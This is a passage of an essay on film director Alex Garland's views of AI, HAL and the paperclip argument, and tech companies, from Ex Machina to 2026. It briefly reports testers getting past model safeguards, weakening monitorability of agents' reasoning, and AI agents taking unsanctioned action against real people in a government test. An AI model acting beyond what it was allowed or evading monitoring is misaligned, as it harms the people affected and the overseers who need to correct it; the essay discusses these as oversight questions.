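Garland knows this argument. When Fridman asked him about HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he called HAL "neutral" and "a version of the paperclip", because HAL's overriding aim is to complete the mission. Fridman said such a machine might destroy everybody on Earth while performing its task, and Garland replied, "Precisely." His film *Annihilation* (2018) is about an alien presence that transforms and kills people without apparent malice. He told Fridman that he had tried not to give the alien human motives, and that such an alien might land on this planet without knowing we were here.

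Garland accepts that a machine could be lethal without being wicked, but he has not explained why this shouldn't frighten him. His sympathy for Ava doesn't give a reason, because it depends on her having an inner life, and his confidence about AIs that have a relationship with humans doesn't apply to the paperclip machine.

It is reasonable to doubt that the danger is so great. Real systems may never pursue one goal as single-mindedly as the imaginary paperclip machine does. Today's generative AI learns from human writing and usually understands what people mean by a request, which the paperclip machine fails to do. Faults may also appear first in weaker systems, giving developers time to correct them. But a system could understand what people want and still pursue something else, and early faults help only if somebody notices them and can fix the cause.

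### Whether rules and oversight are holding

Some recent evidence supports Garland. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which did not exist in 2015, now tests leading models, often before their release. In December 2025 the government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. That is how checks and balances should work, although the testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. The result also mainly concerns people who try to misuse an AI, and is weaker evidence of how the AI will behave when nobody is misusing it.

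The evidence on that question is worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with growing independence, will always behave as intended. Companies therefore use another AI to monitor the agent's actions and read its written reasoning. This is close to Garland's hope for Ava, that people could inspect a machine's motives. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

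Such failures have already happened. During a routine test in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI noticed, investigated and published what it had learned, which counts in favour of oversight, but the rules had not prevented the agents' actions.

Developers have not settled on enforcing rules as Garland imagined, either. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which describes the document the company uses to shape the character of its AI model, Claude. The document mostly explains reasons for behaving well instead of listing rules, though it keeps some firm rules for especially high-stakes cases. This is closer to how Garland says people bring up children than to how he said they could treat machines. It may well work better than a list, because a machine that understands the reason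 for a rule can apply it to a case no one foresaw. But a machine, like a person, can also understand a reason and not act on it.

Mills (2026) suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, Garland could turn out to be right about the machines while people become less able to confirm it. This would be a problem for his remedy, checks and balances, which are a form of accountability. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI undermines accountability when people can't monitor it. A regulator who can't find out what an AI did, or why, has no good way to decide how much power the AI should have.

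## The people who run technology companies, and generative AI since 2024

Garland looks to checks and balances to keep AI safe, but he thinks the companies that build it have escaped them. He was already saying in 2015 that these companies needed watching. Since then he has become much ruder about the people who run them, and interviewers have begun asking him about generative AI, which produces text or images on request.

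### "Like NASA in the 60s"

In 2015 O'Sullivan asked him what the fascination with robots and AI showed about people. Garland didn't know. He thought there had been no breakthrough in AI research around 2012 that could explain the fashion for films about AI, given that films take about three years to make. He guessed that the fascination had more to do with the enormous technology companies, whose power was growing very fast and which held detailed records on individuals. People feel uneasy when a search engine predicts what they are about to type. "It's actually the tech company, but it can seem to be the machine," he said.

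There had in fact been a breakthrough in autumn 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest so easily that much of the field switched to its methods. ChatGPT builds on that work. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed, so Garland may still be right about the films. But someone who watches only the companies can miss a change in what the technology can do.

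Garland told Scientific American that the wave of AI films was really about surveillance. One of the financiers of *Ex Machina* had doubted that audiences would believe Nathan could gather data through people's phones. Garland was amazed that this person could accept a walking, talking robot but not that. Then Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency was collecting, which was more than Garland had imagined.

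Garland was still fairly fond of the companies. He compared them to NASA in the 1960s and said they were doing work "I desperately want done", such as funding DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. But he told the Washington Free Beacon that he didn't care whether they were doing anything wrong: "They need oversight because they've got so much power." He said *Ex Machina* was "paranoid not about AIs, but about big tech companies".

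This is his best argument about the companies, because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Kind people can make mistakes or sell the business to someone worse, and the damage will be greater if the business is powerful.

### Devs and the tech genius

Garland's eight-part television series *Devs* began in March 2020. Lily Chan is an engineer at the quantum-computing company Amaya, and her boyfriend disappears soon after joining its secret development division. The division has built a machine that shows scenes from the past and predicts the future. Amaya's chief executive, Forest, wants it because his daughter has died, and he treats anyone who gets in the way as expendable. Near the end, viewers learn that the V in "Devs" is a Roman U, which makes the name *Deus*, the Latin for God.

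Garland called *Devs* a companion piece to *Ex Machina* in The A.V. Club's *Devs creator Alex Garland on Silicon Valley’s “cult” vibe*, though the series is not mainly about AI. It grew partly out of what he saw as the churchlike atmosphere of product launches, and he recalled the fever around Steve Jobs. He told Quartz that companies offer a new smartphone as "a kind of devotional object", and that people should always distrust cults. He toured Google's quantum laboratories before filming and came away with more respect for individual researchers, but not for the companies that employ them.

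When someone in *Devs* calls Forest a tech genius, another character objects that he is an entrepreneur. In Uproxx's *Alex Garland On Creating ‘Devs’*, Garland said that the public gives tech leaders "a kind of messianic quality", and that they often seem to take it for themselves. He told Fridman that this might happen when a person who has made more money than anyone else starts to treat the money as proof of unusual gifts, and then of virtue. He said that "it's other people that keep us sane", and that someone convinced of their own virtue stops listening to people who disagree.

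Garland told Fridman that some people in the industry were "very, very smart and very benign" and that others "scare the hell out of me". He disliked the greed in Silicon Valley generally, which he thought matched Wall Street's in the 1980s, except that the bankers had enjoyed being sharks while the technologists hid their greed behind T-shirts and cool cafes.

Fridman also asked about Elon Musk's companies in the 2020 interview, in a passage reproduced in AI Podcast Clips' *Elon Musk as Inspiration for Science Fiction*. Garland said he felt supportive of what Musk was doing. He had just bought a Tesla, and he was almost sure that the company, which had kicked the fossil fuel industry "in the face", was a very good thing for everybody. He admired what Musk had built, though he distrusted the reverence surrounding technology leaders.

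Garland made his main political complaint in late 2019, when he told Gizmodo that people can't vote out a technology company. They could refuse to buy its products, he said, but "it's not a vote any of us ever really make". At New York Comic Con that year, he praised the framers of the US Constitution for dividing up power because they knew it was dangerous. He said some corporations now had more power than most countries and "no checks and balances on them at all".

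That was an exaggeration, since US regulators had fined Facebook $5 billion a few months earlier over its handling of users' privacy. But Facebook took in about $70 billion that year, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, still controlled most of the shareholder votes, so the fine did little to change who was in charge.

The complaint also weakens a reason Garland gave Fridman only months later for not being anxious about AI, which was that humans had learned to put checks and balances into their governments. If the companies building AI are outside those checks, humans haven't yet applied that lesson to AI.

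### Social media algorithms

When Garland told Fridman that social media worried him more than AI did, Fridman pointed out that the algorithms deciding what each user sees are a form of AI. Garland replied that these algorithms have a conscious or unconscious bias that comes from their makers. He thought nobody had considered carefully enough how dangerous it was to let the algorithms create echo chambers, and he blamed "the naivety of the people who are constructing the algorithms".

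Engineers give such a system a target, for example keeping users on the site for longer. It learns from the behaviour of millions of people which posts do that, and shows more of them. If angry posts hold people's attention, users will see a lot of them, even though nobody at the company chose to promote anger. The engineers did choose the target, and managers can keep it or drop it once they see the effects, so Garland has good reason to hold them responsible. But the engineers were naive about how an AI pursues its target, and nobody can correct that kind of naivety without studying the AI.

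The harm may be smaller than he feared. During the 2020 US election, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that some Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable change in those users' political attitudes. However, the experiment lasted only three months and could not undo the effects of years of earlier use.

### ChatGPT and Studio Ghibli

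By April 2024 ChatGPT had been available for well over a year, and Garland had never tried it. In Big Issue's *Civil War director Alex Garland on ChatGPT, 28 Years Later* he said he was "quite distant" from that world and didn't know whether people reached ChatGPT through a computer or an app, calling it a "total mystery". It embarrassed him when people called his work prescient. He said *Ex Machina* was a reaction to a conversation others were already having.

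In spring 2025, ChatGPT users were turning their photographs into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and the White House posted one too. BroBible's *We Asked ‘Ex Machina’ Director Alex Garland About ChatGPT’s New Ability* quotes Garland's answer, which began, "It's coming. What are you going to do?" He said that artists had always offered different perspectives and in some sense competed with each other, and that "perhaps a new voice has entered into that realm". People's opinions of it were not exactly irrelevant, he said, but it was "like the tide coming in".

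Studio Ghibli is an odd example of a new voice, since people liked the pictures because they imitated an old one. In his printed answer, Garland doesn't address whether the studio had agreed to the imitation, whether anyone had copied its films to train the system, or whether artists should be paid when a machine can produce their style in seconds. Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, called one piece of AI animation "an insult to life itself" in 2016. Italiano's *‘Warfare’ Directors Alex Garland And Ray Mendoza Take Us Inside The Making* lists AI in filmmaking among the subjects of the full video interview, so Garland may have said more there.

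His comparison with human artists has some merit. Artists imitate each other all the time, and copyright law generally protects particular works, not a style. Copying whole films to train a system is different, and artists, authors and publishers have sued AI companies over that kind of copying. A human imitator also needs years of practice and can draw only so many pictures, so one imitator doesn't threaten a whole profession's income.

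The tide is a worse comparison, and Garland undermined it himself. "To me, the problem is not actually AI itself," he continued, but the motives of the people running the companies "that are bringing it in". Unlike a tide, generative AI depends on people to bring it in. They can do so on different terms, and sometimes others can make them. Later in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, although the authors had not stopped the technology.

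In the rest of the answer, Garland said the leaders' sense of their own omniscience seemed limitless and that they saw themselves as messianic. He said they were unelected, had more power than politicians, and were "not accountable at the moment to anybody". He thought some of them were crazy but named no one. Many readers will have thought of Musk, who was then working for President Trump and cutting government departments. The interview doesn't show whether Garland, who had bought one of Musk's cars, had changed his mind about him.

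### "An intense dislike"

In June 2025, Film Stories asked Garland whether he had known about Silicon Valley's crazier plans for AI while he was writing *Devs*. He said that in effect he had, because he had heard those conversations. He remembered rich people with religious-type theories of the universe, such as the idea that everyone is living in a simulation. He said they took their money as proof that they were special, so their theories put them "in the Jesus role", which he called predictable, pathetic and narcissistic. In his account, other people suppressed their doubts around these leaders, as they do around film stars, and he suspected that some hoped to get rich too.

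The director Ari Aster has also noticed the religious tone. Film Stories' *Devs* (2025), an essay on the series, quotes him as saying of AI engineers, "They talk about it as a god." Garland's scorn is a little awkward because some people in the industry share his hope that machines will outlive humanity. In his defence, he has never claimed a special part in bringing that about.

The remark about "an intense dislike of tech companies and their leaders" came earlier in the interview, when the interviewer asked whether growing inequality had caused today's political divisions. Garland called the companies an accelerant, but he thought the main cause was that people had forgotten the lessons of two world wars.

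### A24's posters and its deal with Google DeepMind

A24, the studio that Garland works with most, has also used generative AI in its marketing. It released *Ex Machina* in the United States and later made *Civil War* and *Warfare* with him. In April 2024 it advertised *Civil War* with five pictures of ruined American landmarks. Fans noticed that a car had three doors and that two Chicago towers, which really stand side by side, were on opposite banks of a river. According to PetaPixel's *A24 Criticized For Using AI-Generated Movie Posters for ‘Civil War’* (2024), an unnamed source close to the film confirmed that the images were made with AI. Garland does not appear to have commented on them.

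On 22 June 2026, A24 and Google DeepMind announced a research partnership. Google DeepMind is the successor to the laboratory whose funding Garland had welcomed in 2015. Google said the partnership would cover several projects and help artists develop new techniques, and that filmmakers would help shape the tools. Google is also investing $75 million in A24, according to Dawn's *Google's DeepMind, film studio A24 sign research deal* (2026). Some of A24's audience objected. A spokesperson responded, in TheWrap's *A24 Defends AI Partnership After Backlash*, that the studio would "rather have a seat at the table than on the sidelines".

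That is a reasonable aim, since tools that filmmakers have tested will probably suit them better. But a studio that has taken Google's money is less free to criticise Google.

Garland is not known to have expressed a view of the deal. His latest known interview on AI or the technology companies is the one from June 2025, a year before the announcement. He has another science fiction film coming from A24, starring Zendaya. mxdwn Movies' *Alex Garland Archives* lists it under October 2026. Its plot has not been published, so it gives no indication of his current views.

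### What changed after 2015

Garland's tone changed most. In 2015 he didn't want to "sound alarmist" about the companies, and ten years later he disliked them intensely. He was already complaining in 2019 that nobody could vote their leaders out, and in 2020 he was calling those leaders messianic, so ChatGPT can't have started the change.

Garland's reasons changed too. At first he said that the companies needed oversight because they were powerful, even if they were doing nothing wrong. By 2025 he was talking much more about their leaders' narcissism. The older reason is better, because outsiders can't see into a chief executive's mind, and if bad character is the problem, a company can answer that its own leader is modest and thoughtful, so it should be left alone.

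He was also talking about a different kind of AI in 2015, when his hopes were for conscious machines that did not exist. The question about Studio Ghibli concerned a product that anyone could use. He has not said that ChatGPT is conscious. When he used the phrase "a new voice", which might suggest that he thinks of it as a fellow artist, he qualified it with "perhaps" and did not say whether the system understands or feels anything. His remarks about Ava are therefore not an endorsement of ChatGPT, and his anger at its makers does not show that he has given up on conscious machines.

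There is little sign that Garland's view of AI itself changed. In 2020 he said he had never shared the fear of it, and in 2025 he said technology leaders concerned him "more than the concept of AI itself", which leaves room for some concern about AI. By then there were new AI systems to examine, and his opinion may have stayed the same because he had looked at them closely and found nothing alarming, or because he hadn't looked. His comments to the Big Issue make it more likely that he hadn't looked.

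### Whether people can take all the blame

Garland's habit of blaming people works well for some harms. If a company collects private data through people's phones, somebody decided to do that, and a better boss could have decided against it. The same is true of training an image generator on artists' work without asking them. How clever the AI is makes little difference to who is at fault.

AI agents are harder to fit in, because they work with little supervision. When agents took unapproved action against real people in AISI's test, perhaps no one at the company that made them had wanted this. The company is still responsible, because it chose to release a system it couldn't fully predict, and the less it could predict, the more reckless that choice was. The law already treats some manufacturers this way, since someone injured by a defective product often doesn't have to prove that the maker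 was careless.

People can still take the blame, but blaming them may not fix the problem. If honest, modest and well-supervised people ran every AI company, they would probably stop taking data without permission, but they still wouldn't know how to guarantee that an agent would behave as they intended. They might hold it back until they did know, which would make everyone safer, but the problem they were waiting to solve would be a problem with AI itself. Garland came close to admitting this in 2020, when he told Fridman that people who are neither naive nor dark sometimes make things that turn out badly "despite their best intentions". His statement that the problem is not AI itself is therefore wrong about agents, even if he is right about who should answer for them.

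It fits conscious machines even less well. Garland wants them to have something like human rights, and a being with an adult's freedom normally has an adult's responsibility. Parents don't go to prison for what their grown-up children do. If Ava is a person, she must take some of the blame for leaving Caleb behind the locked door.

Garland would probably answer, as he did to Fridman, that her captivity shaped her. But the same excuse applies to the technology leaders, since by his own account wealth and flattery made them what they are. He called their thinking pathetic in an interview with Film Stories, but also said there that a reasonable environment produces reasonable people.

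If he applied that principle to them, he would spend less time on their personalities and more on their surroundings. *Silicon Valley as Cult?* (Sebastián-Martín, 2021), a paper on *Devs*, opens with a warning from the science fiction writer Joanna Russ that what people call technology is really "the entire social system that surrounds us". For an AI company, that system includes investors who want a return, rivals who will overtake it if it pauses, and customers who, as Garland complained to Gizmodo, keep using products that make them uneasy. A new chief executive would face the same pressures. A law that applied to every company would remove at least one of them, because a company could slow down without losing its place to a rival.
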